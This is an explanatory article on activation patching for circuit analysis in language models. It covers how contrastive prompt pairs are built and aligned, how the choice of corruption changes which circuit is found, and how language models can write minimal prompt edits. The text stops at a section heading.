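# Using language models to write contrastive prompt pairs for circuit analysis

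## What activation patching needs from a pair of prompts

Circuit analysis is a way to find which internal parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. In most circuit analysis experiments, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, moves internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. What the experiment can reveal depends on how the two prompts differ. Researchers have mostly written these pairs by hand or filled them in from sentence templates, but they have recently begun to use language models for parts of that job. The target model is the one being studied, and the generator model writes or edits the prompts, though one model can do both.

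The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019, continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: output whichever name is not the subject of the last clause.

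### Tokens, heads and circuits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. At each position the model holds a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is a more likely continuation. An activation is any intermediate value in this computation.

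A circuit is the subset of components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for their task. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. They measured the behaviour with the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

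### Patching in three runs

To find out which components matter, the researcher needs a second prompt, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now the right answer is "John". The original sentence is the clean prompt and the altered one is the corrupted prompt (many papers say "counterfactual"). Together they form a contrastive pair. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out activation patching as three runs of the target model:

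1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its stored clean value and lets the rest of the network carry on from there.

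If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", the component carries information that matters for the choice of name. Zhang and Nanda put the result on a common scale by dividing the recovery by the whole gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6, so patching this component closes 60% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. The effect is 0 if patching a component changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean logit difference.

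A patch can score in the middle of the scale without carrying any information about the names. If it damages the model until both names score equally, the logit difference is 0 and the formula returns 2/5 = 0.4. Nanda warns about this in *Attribution Patching*, as do Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, who suggest checking the two logits separately. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference more than other metrics because it ignores components that raise "Mary" and "John" equally.

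The same pair also works in the other direction. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. If noising lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, the fraction above comes to 0.8, a loss of 0.2. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are asymmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If a component C needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore C, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks C. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone does no harm. Wang and colleagues found something like the second arrangement in GPT-2 small, where backup heads start copying the name when the usual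 heads are disabled. A search that uses only noising will tend to underrate heads that have a backup.

In either direction, patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences are in English, introduce two people, and call for a name next. The parts of the model that handle these facts behave much the same in both runs, so swapping their activations changes little. Nanda sees this as the point of the method, because one can study how the model picks the right name without first working out how it determines that a name comes next. But the experiment gives no information about anything the two prompts share. Changing the second prompt changes what the experiment can detect, as these variants of the sentence show (adapted from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda).

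| Second prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which name occurs twice, and with it both the name and the position of the indirect object |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | The name of the indirect object, which still comes first |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The order of the names |
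| When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to | none | Whether any name occurs twice |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | none | All the names, and whether any occurs twice |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring, because they help identify what each component tracks, and wide changes for confirming a finished circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) go further in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, writing that "the counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent." Their view implies that putting "Alice" in the second clause slightly changes the task, and changing the corruption can change which components come out as important.

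### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component it tests. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small that is cheap. It stops being cheap quickly: Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate based on the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the score as

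$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

where $a$ is the activation of the component, $M$ is the metric (here the logit difference) and the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the score of every component at once.

The score estimates how much the logit difference would change if the corrupted activation replaced the clean one in the clean run. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (1.0, 0.5) in the clean run and (0.2, 0.5) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (2, −1). The corrupted activation minus the clean one is (−0.8, 0), so the score is −1.6, and the patch would lower the logit difference from 3 to an estimated 1.4. A component that supports the right answer therefore gets a negative score.

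Papers differ on the sign of the attribution score. Nanda subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one and takes the gradient on the corrupted run, which estimates the effect of the opposite patch, clean into corrupted. Mueller and colleagues also subtract corrupted from clean, but take the gradient on the clean input. From here on, the attribution score means the corrupted activation minus the clean one, multiplied by the gradient on the clean run. Syed and colleagues rank connections by the score's absolute value, so the sign doesn't affect their ranking, but it is still needed to tell helpful components from harmful ones.

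Attribution patching uses a linear approximation of a nonlinear network, so its estimates can be well off. On a task where a small model completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores matched true patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice too large. Kramár and colleagues traced missed components to two causes. The first is a saturated attention weight, where the gradient is close to zero even though the full swap would change the weight a lot. The second is a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so that a small error in one of them can bring the estimated total close to zero. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error arises later in the network and not at the patched component. Their correction adds the next term of the expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$,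 where $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $H$ describes the curvature of the metric. A multi-step version cut the error by up to 82% on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Rankings seem to be more reliable than individual scores. Averaged over three tasks, Syed and colleagues recovered known circuits better with attribution patching than an earlier method did with real patches. A common compromise is to screen all components with attribution patching and then check the top ones with real patching.

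The prompts enter this arithmetic through $\delta$. A badly matched pair has large differences everywhere, but these may not ruin the approximation. Kramár and colleagues tried attribution patching with two unrelated fragments of text and found it "only somewhat less effective". The main problem with a poor pair is probably that nobody can say what the difference between the prompts was, even though the method still returns a decent ranking of the components that respond to it.

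### Why the tokens have to line up

Each activation belongs to a position, and the formula subtracts one run from the other position by position. Suppose the clean prompt has 14 positions, and the corrupted prompt replaces "Mary" with a name that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits in two. The corrupted prompt then has 15 positions, so the subtraction has no meaning and the code stops with an error, which is the harmless outcome.

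Trimming or padding the longer prompt so that the code runs is harmful, because everything after the new name has still moved one place to the right. Position 10 holds the second "John" in the clean prompt and the comma in the corrupted one. GPT-2 small detects the repeated name at this position, but the difference there now mostly reflects the contrast between a name and a punctuation mark. The model produces its answer from the clean prompt's last word, "to", at position 14, where the corrupted prompt has "drink". The resulting scores look no different from valid ones. Matching words by role instead of by position number helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem in GPT-2, because the model adds a vector for the position itself. The second "John" at position 11 therefore differs from the second "John" at position 10 even before the first layer.

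Prompts of equal length can still be misaligned. "After the party Mary and John left, so Mary gave a drink to" also has 14 tokens, and its correct answer is "John", as it should be. But patching would compare "the" with "Mary" at position 2 and "Mary" with "John" at position 4, without producing an error message.

A second alignment problem arises when researchers average scores over many pairs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two solutions. With full alignment, all prompts come from one template, so position 7 means the same thing in each. With partial alignment, only certain roles match. Wang and colleagues used partial alignment for their 15 templates and identified five roles by hand: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the token after it, the second mention of the subject, and the last token. Researchers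 who average by position without such work assume perfect alignment, which Haklay and colleagues call "an impractical assumption for most datasets". Automatic methods often add up the scores over all positions instead. Different examples then don't need to match each other, but the two prompts in each pair still do, because the subtraction happens before the scores are added up.

### The other conditions on a pair

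A pair of prompts must meet five conditions, and ordinary code enforces only the first. The prompts must be aligned, the answer must change between them, only the intended property may differ, each answer must be a single token, and the target model must behave as expected on both prompts.

If the answer stays the same, there is nothing for a patch to restore. In the third row of the table, the names trade places and "Mary" remains correct, so the logit difference might be 3 in one run and 2.9 in the other. The denominator of the normalised effect is then 0.1, and a meaningless change of 0.05 registers as an effect of 0.5. Mueller and colleagues use such prompts with a different measure, to find where the model stores the position of the subject. The prompts in the last two rows meet the condition more weakly. They have no right answer, so the model's preference for "Mary" should fade without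 turning into a preference for "John". Wang and colleagues used the version with three new names. Nanda finds a three-name prompt easier to reason about, since the corrupted run then doesn't require the circuit at all.

An unintended difference between the prompts is a confound. If the writer of the corrupted prompt also changes "gave a drink to" to "bought a drink for", the lengths still match and the answer is still "John", but any head that responds to the verb or the preposition will show an effect. Even a one-word edit can introduce a confound. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both which name is the indirect object and where that name appears, so a head that tracks names can look the same as one that tracks positions. Some confounds can't be seen in the text. Nanda notes that "John" is two to three times as common as "Mary", and that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises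 "John" by about 1 logit relative to "Mary", when the whole logit difference is only about 3. Running every pair again with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped cancels this bias.

The answers have to be single tokens because the metric uses the logits at only one position, right after the prompt. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, open models from Google and Alibaba, split numbers into digits. For these models, 91 and 97 both start with the token "9", so the logit difference between them is zero regardless of what the model has computed. Mueller and colleagues left both models out of their arithmetic circuit analysis for this reason. They also checked that every name in their indirect-object prompts was one token in all the models they tested. Because a pair's validity depends on the tokenizer, the same text can work for Llama-3.1 and be useless for Gemma-2.

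The last condition is that the target model can do the task on both prompts. GPT-2 small correctly answered only 6% of a set of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, although each question stated the colour, so it has no working behaviour on this task to trace. Failures on the corrupted prompt are easier to miss. The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 answered all of the same questions correctly when the options were lettered A to D, but only 52% when the letters were random. Patching between such prompts confuses the effect of changing the letters with the effect of the model's failure to handle the new ones. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cities and countries that a small model predicted well in both prompts. In one part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues discard every example on which the model fails.

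Discarding prompts the model gets wrong requires a definition of success, and definitions vary. Mueller and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gets 92% of indirect-object sentences right when it has to produce the name and 99% when it only has to rank the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model on the paper's own prompts. Filtering also narrows the conclusion, since a circuit found only on successes may not explain the errors.

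### What people decide before the search begins

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the workflow behind most circuit studies and automate one step of it, the repeated patching. On GPT-2 small their algorithm, ACDC, picked out 68 of about 32,000 connections for one task, and earlier manual work had found all 68. Before it can start, though, a person has to settle four things (and also how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or single neurons). The task in question, greater-than, illustrates them:

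- The behaviour: the model completes a range of years with a later year.
- The prompt distribution: sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", with different years.
- The corruption: the starting year ends in 01, so that the sentence no longer rules out particular endings.
- The metric: the probability of endings above 17 minus the probability of the rest.

The four depend on one another. The metric requires endings that are single tokens, the corruption requires a template with a slot for the year, and the behaviour has to be one that the target model shows reliably. Researchers also use the corrupted prompt at the end of the study to test faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left intact. They usually do this by replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. A flawed pair can therefore distort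 the search for the circuit and the faithfulness test in the same way, in which case the test will not reveal the flaw.

All this makes a new task a lot of work to set up, so researchers have reason to reuse old ones. The old tasks come with templates, lists of suitable names and a corruption that others have already tried. People have also worked out circuits for them by hand, which researchers can use to test a new method. Conmy and colleagues used five such circuits, two of them in tiny models compiled from known programs, and added a task about continuing repeated text. Syed and colleagues used three: indirect objects, greater-than and Python documentation. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, from May 2026, uses GPT-2 small and the indirect-object sentence again for practical reasons: the single-token answer is easy to score, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is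 an existing literature for comparison.

Mueller and colleagues included school science questions from an existing test, such as "How does a tiger get stripes?" with four possible answers. Each question is worded differently, so they share no slot where one fact could be swapped for another. The researchers could shuffle and relabel the answers, but they did not change the content. Their pairs can help trace how a model gets from the right option to its letter, but are much less suited to tracing how it arrives at the fact that tigers inherit their stripes.

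Software has done little to reduce this effort. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a circuit discovery toolkit that checks pairs automatically, compares existing toolkits and finds that none makes a corrupted prompt from a clean one: "all assume the user supplies both halves".

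## How different prompts give different circuits for the same task

Whoever supplies the prompts for a circuit search affects the result by choosing the clean prompts and how to corrupt them. Researchers have searched for the circuit behind indirect object identification many times, often in the same small model, so there is good evidence of what happens when only the prompts change. Different valid sets of pairs often lead to different components, though they should lead to roughly the same ones if the task had one circuit.

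### What each corruption isolates

Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", to explain how the corrupted prompt affects what patching finds. If the corrupted prompt is an Italian translation, patching locates the components that represent the language of the text. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching locates those that handle the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the components that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall. All three are reasonable experiments on nearly the same sentence, but they should find different components.

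The variants of the sentence about Mary and John work the same way. A head that detects only that the second name is repeated should show no effect when the two names are swapped throughout, but a large effect when "Alice" replaces the second "John".

Zhang and Nanda found a difference of this kind in GPT-2 small. In most of their experiments, they corrupted only the second mention of the subject (the John who gives the drink). They averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. They missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They recommend trying several choices of word wherever the task allows it.

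### Replacing words or adding noise

Their main comparison, from 2023, was between two ways of corrupting the same word. Token replacement swaps the word for a similar one, as in all the examples so far. The other method adds Gaussian noise (random numbers) to the vector that represents the word when it enters the model. Noise is convenient because it needs no second sentence to align with the first, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data.

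The two methods found different heads. With the probability of the right name as the metric, replacement found three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but neither of the two that detect the repetition. Noise found two of the first group and one of the second. It also made a head that helps detect the repetition look harmful to the answer. On a factual recall task in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak under replacement, which hardly stood out.

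To explain the difference, Zhang and Nanda examined the model's attention heads. On clean prompts, the copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After token replacement they did the same, with the names' roles swapped. After noise they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on the right one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the steering heads recovered the full logit difference under replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information, and they recommend replacement whenever a suitable word exists. They call this evidence tentative, and replacement does not always produce flatter results than noise. On some arithmetic tasks, its peaks were sharper.

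The strength of the noise also affects which circuit is found. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tried nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Identical circuits score 1. The selected components shifted as the amplitude rose, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, near an amplitude of 0.2. This is probably because weak noise leaves the answer intact and strong noise removes it, while noise in between does one or the other depending on the random draw. Heimersheim and Nanda also mention that a model can still recover the right completion when the noise is only slightly weaker than usual.

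Méloux and colleagues conclude that changing the amplitude of a corruption amounts to asking a different question about the model, so researchers should report results for a range of amplitudes. Written prompts have no amplitude setting, but their corruptions also vary in size, from swapping one name for a similar one to replacing three names with new ones.

### Pairs on which a known circuit fails

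Researchers can also hold a circuit fixed and look for pairs on which it fails, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each of the million pairs, they ran the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues on the clean prompt, with everything outside the circuit set to its value from the corrupted prompt. They then compared the output with the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case, where the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's most likely next word was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them".

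Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers speculate that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. But the other four involve a basketball. In all ten, going by the usual gender of the names, a man gives something to a woman, and the corrupted prompt names only men. If the model uses gender to help pick the name, replacing the names with three new ones will sometimes remove a cue that the circuit doesn't cover. A careful person could easily write such a pair without noticing anything wrong with it.

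These pairs are a harsher test than those Wang and colleagues used, because the place and the object can differ as well as the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that neither plays any part in the published explanation of the circuit. Their measure is also strict, since it covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the usual logit difference compares just two names. When they kept the place and object the same within each pair, the average fell from 5.15 to 0.59, but the worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs, with everything mixed, its top prediction matched the full model's.

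An average over a few dozen pairs can miss such failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent pairs, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% probability of being an upper bound on the true 99th percentile of the divergence. The bound applies only to pairs from the same source as the sample. Their sentences drew on eight possible objects, so the bound would not cover sentences that use a different object.

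### Corruptions that remove the same information

The choice of corruption sometimes matters much less. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied ESM-3, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice. When the researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, ESM-3 could use the other copy to predict it. Its predictions were right 99% of the time for identical copies and 79% of the time for copies that had diverged through mutation.

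To find the circuit, they corrupted the copy without the hidden amino acid and compared the results of four methods: replacing every amino acid with a similar one, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, and masking all of it. As a control, they applied the same corruptions to an unrelated segment at the same distance on the other side. This hurt the predictions much less, so the model was relying on the repeat in particular.

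Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits. The larger circuits from the other methods contained most of the same components, and a circuit found with one corruption stayed about as faithful when Pomerants and colleagues tested it with another. They also compared individual neurons for the diverged copies, and 83% of the neurons found with similar replacements were found again with shuffling. They conclude that the corruption affects the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

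This is compatible with the results on Mary and John. All four protein corruptions remove the information that the segment occurs twice, whereas the variants of the Mary and John sentence change different things. Which information a corruption removes seems to matter more than how it removes it. Gaussian noise is a partial exception, perhaps because it produces inputs so unlike the model's training data. ESM-3 was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble what it was trained on. Pomerants and colleagues also built their circuits from whole heads and MLP layers, and two circuits can share most of their heads but connect them differently.

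### The same task in different words

Circuits can also differ when there is no corrupted prompt at all. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used a method called ACC++, which traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt:

1. It starts from the components that directly affect the score of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, it takes the two positions between which the head moves information, and splits what earlier components wrote there into separate signals.
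3. It removes the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention to that position falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit.
4. It repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals, and so works back towards the input.

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 sentences about indirect objects. They used 15 templates that differ in surface wording, put the two names in both orders, and wrote 100 sentences for each combination. They then traced a circuit for each sentence the model completed correctly and grouped the circuits by similarity.

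The circuits varied in different ways in the three models. In GPT-2 small, they formed two clearly separate families, depending on whether the subject or the indirect object came first, so changing the order was enough to change the circuit even though the answer stayed the same. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, showed little sign of that division, and its circuits grouped mainly by the wording of the template. In Gemma-2 2B, neither order nor template explained much of the variation, and two circuits from the same template were about as different as two from anywhere in the data.

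Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single circuit for the task. The strength of that conclusion depends on what counts as the same circuit. The families of circuits were most distinct when they counted two connections as the same only if both carried the same signal, and much less clear when they compared only the heads or only the connections. The circuits may therefore share many of the same heads and differ partly in the signals those heads pass to one another. Franco and colleagues suggest describing each family by its most typical member, which is more useful than describing 3,000 separate circuits.

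Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reached a similar result with ordinary clean and corrupted prompts in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. One task was subject-verb agreement, where "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" for a plural one. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small.

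Some of the variation in published circuits comes from sampling. With a standard scoring method, a new sample of prompts from the same templates gives a somewhat different circuit. Wu and colleagues reduced this variation with a better score. The standard method multiplies the total change in an activation by its average gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Theirs divides the path into steps and multiplies the change within each step by the gradient at that step, so a steep gradient counts only to the extent that the activation changes in that step. The resulting circuits were at least as stable from sample to sample, and often more so. Differences between templates, by contrast, come from the model.

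Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because the task can be worded in unlimited ways, and that nobody can rely on a circuit to control a model's behaviour on wordings they haven't tried. In one example, they took a circuit that promotes plural verbs in one sentence and patched it into another, and the model came to favour singular verbs. They also examined models trained to have very few nonzero weights, hoping these would merge the circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for several purposes.

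The practical warning seems right, but the argument from unlimited wordings is weaker than it looks, because an unlimited number of templates could still share a few circuits. The templates for subject-verb agreement fell into only two groups. The harder problem, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has a principled way to predict which templates will fall into the same group.

There is also evidence that the circuits have a common core. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) compared seven circuits of 500 connections each in GPT-2 small. One came from an average over 1,000 indirect-object sentences and the other six from single sentences. All seven shared 66 connections, or 13% of each circuit.

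Méloux and colleagues report partly contrary results. Averaged over three models and their tasks, circuits from paraphrased prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.799. The index was only 0.561 for bootstrap samples, which researchers make by drawing repeatedly from the same prompts and allowing duplicates. By that measure, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues show the two separate groups. Averages can also agree when individual cases don't, so if every paraphrased data set mixes several wordings, the resulting circuits will resemble one another however different the wordings are.

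### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

A more direct check is to find a circuit on one version of a task and test it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on 32 versions of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each version kept the rule that determines the answer and changed something else, such as the number of people in the sentence, active or passive voice, or names versus single letters. They found a circuit for each version from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the second version than that version's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

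| Task | Versions | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The last three columns count pairs of versions across the three models. Entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, uses prompts that list the object in each box and then have the model name the object in one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For indirect objects, both circuits transferred in only 3 of 21 cases. The repeated sequences show that a surface change doesn't always matter.

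Transfer in only one direction was the most common result. It could mean that one version needs everything the other does and more, or that two separate mechanisms partly overlap. Pomerants and colleagues found a clear case of the first kind in ESM-3. Their circuit for mutated copies worked fully on identical copies, but the circuit for identical copies did not fully work on mutated ones. Starting from the harder version of a task may therefore give the more general circuit.

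The usual faithfulness test would not have revealed any of this. Rai and colleagues showed why by deliberately mixing two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit had 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. They then ran the search on an equal mixture of the two tasks and got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% were in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, which was at least as faithful on each task as the circuit found for that task alone.

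As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before the search. For each example, they compute the attribution score of every connection and keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total. They compress this set into 20 numbers, cluster the examples by those numbers, and run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task.

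Within a single task, the results were less decisive. In the seven pairs of versions where neither circuit transferred to the other version, clustering mostly separated the two. In four of these pairs, different clusters also produced circuits faithful to different versions, while random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also told the algorithm how many versions there were, because the automatic criterion split these smaller data sets into too many groups. Someone with an unfamiliar set of prompts would not know that number. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

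### Multiple-choice questions

The same issue has led to a dispute about multiple-choice questions. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues corrupt them by changing the option labels, for example from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Wu and Barez object that this leaves the meaning of the question unchanged, so patching mostly finds the connections that match an answer to its label. They instead keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so that patching finds connections that relate the question to the options.

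Wu and Barez are right about what relabelling isolates, although it is a good corruption for studying labels. Their own corruption has a different weakness. It removes the question's topic, wording and facts all at once, and the model may still favour the right option without the question. For three marketing questions, they report the probability Llama-3.2-1B gives the right option minus the average for the wrong ones. Removing the question lowered this difference from 0.96 to 0.53 in one case and from −0.04 to −0.16 in another. In the third, the difference rose from 0.17 to 0.39, so the model did better without the question. The denominator of the normalised effect is then −0.22, so a component that helps the model towards the right answer would appear to harm it.

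Neither corruption makes a different one of the four options correct, which would take a new edit for each question.

### What this means for writing pairs

A set of pairs can meet every condition for patching and still give a misleading circuit. Suppose the model uses head X on one template and head Y on another, and on each template the head it uses has an attribution score of −1 and the other has 0. If each template supplies half of the pairs, both heads average −0.5, so both enter the circuit, although the model never uses them together. If the first template supplies 95% of the pairs, the averages are −0.95 for X and −0.05 for Y, and Y will probably fall below the cutoff. With an even split, a head that helps on one template and does equal harm on the other averages zero and is left out of the circuit. Each pair would pass inspection on its own, whether a person or a language model wrote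 it.

More pairs from the same template don't help with this. Suppose a researcher wants the average score of a head over all the ways of wording a task, and samples $T$ templates at random with $n$ pairs from each. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{T} + \frac{W}{Tn}}$$

where $B$ is the variance between templates and $W$ the variance between pairs from one template. Take $B = 0.16$ and $W = 0.25$. With one template and 100 pairs, the standard error is about 0.40. With one template and 10,000 pairs, it is still 0.40, because only the second term has shrunk. With 20 templates and 5 pairs from each, again 100 pairs in all, it falls to 0.10.

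A stability check on a single template also will not show whether the circuit depends on that template. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. A circuit found with pairs from one template can easily meet that standard if the model treats all the pairs alike, but it may still fail on another template.

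Adding templates fixes the sampling error but brings back the first problem, because an average over several mechanisms describes none of them, however precise it is. It is safer to find a circuit for each template, test each circuit on the other templates, and combine the pairs only where the circuits transfer. This requires a record of which template each pair came from and what the corruption changed. Filling in templates produces that record automatically, but a generator model that writes varied prompts freely doesn't provide one unless asked. Clustering the prompts afterwards has so far worked reliably only where the mechanisms differed most.

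## How well language models write minimal edits

A generator model can write both prompts in a contrastive pair, edit an existing prompt, or write a template or program that produces the pairs. These tasks go wrong in different ways, and most of the evidence so far is about editing.

### Three jobs for a generator model

When the generator writes both prompts, the researcher supplies only a description of the behaviour, and the generator picks the topics, wording and answers. Because it writes the two prompts together, it can fairly easily keep their style the same. The bigger risk is that a generator asked for 500 sentences will use only a few sentence patterns, or mix many patterns without recording which is which. Wu and colleagues found that the pattern alone can change the circuit. The researcher also doesn't know in advance whether the target model can do the task on these prompts.

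When the generator edits an existing prompt, the clean prompt can come from a test or a real conversation, and the researcher can confirm beforehand that the target model shows the behaviour on it. The generator writes only the edit. It may change too little, so the answer stays the same, or too much, so several properties change at once. If a person wrote the clean prompt, every pair also contrasts human writing with machine writing. The generator may also edit the same prompt differently each time. Mueller and colleagues consider it crucial that each clean prompt keeps the same counterfactual throughout an evaluation, so researchers should save the edits instead of generating new ones for each experiment.

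A generator can also write a template or program once and let ordinary code produce the pairs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an algorithm to change a fact or a rule in a deduction problem so that the model should choose a different token at one step, while preserving the prompt's format and length. CircuitKIT, the toolkit mentioned earlier, also corrupts prompts by rule. A person can check a short program more easily than a thousand pairs, but a mistake in the program affects every pair. If its list of replacement names contains only men's names, for example, gender becomes a confound throughout the data. A single template also covers only one wording of the task.

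### Edits that change the answer and edits that are small

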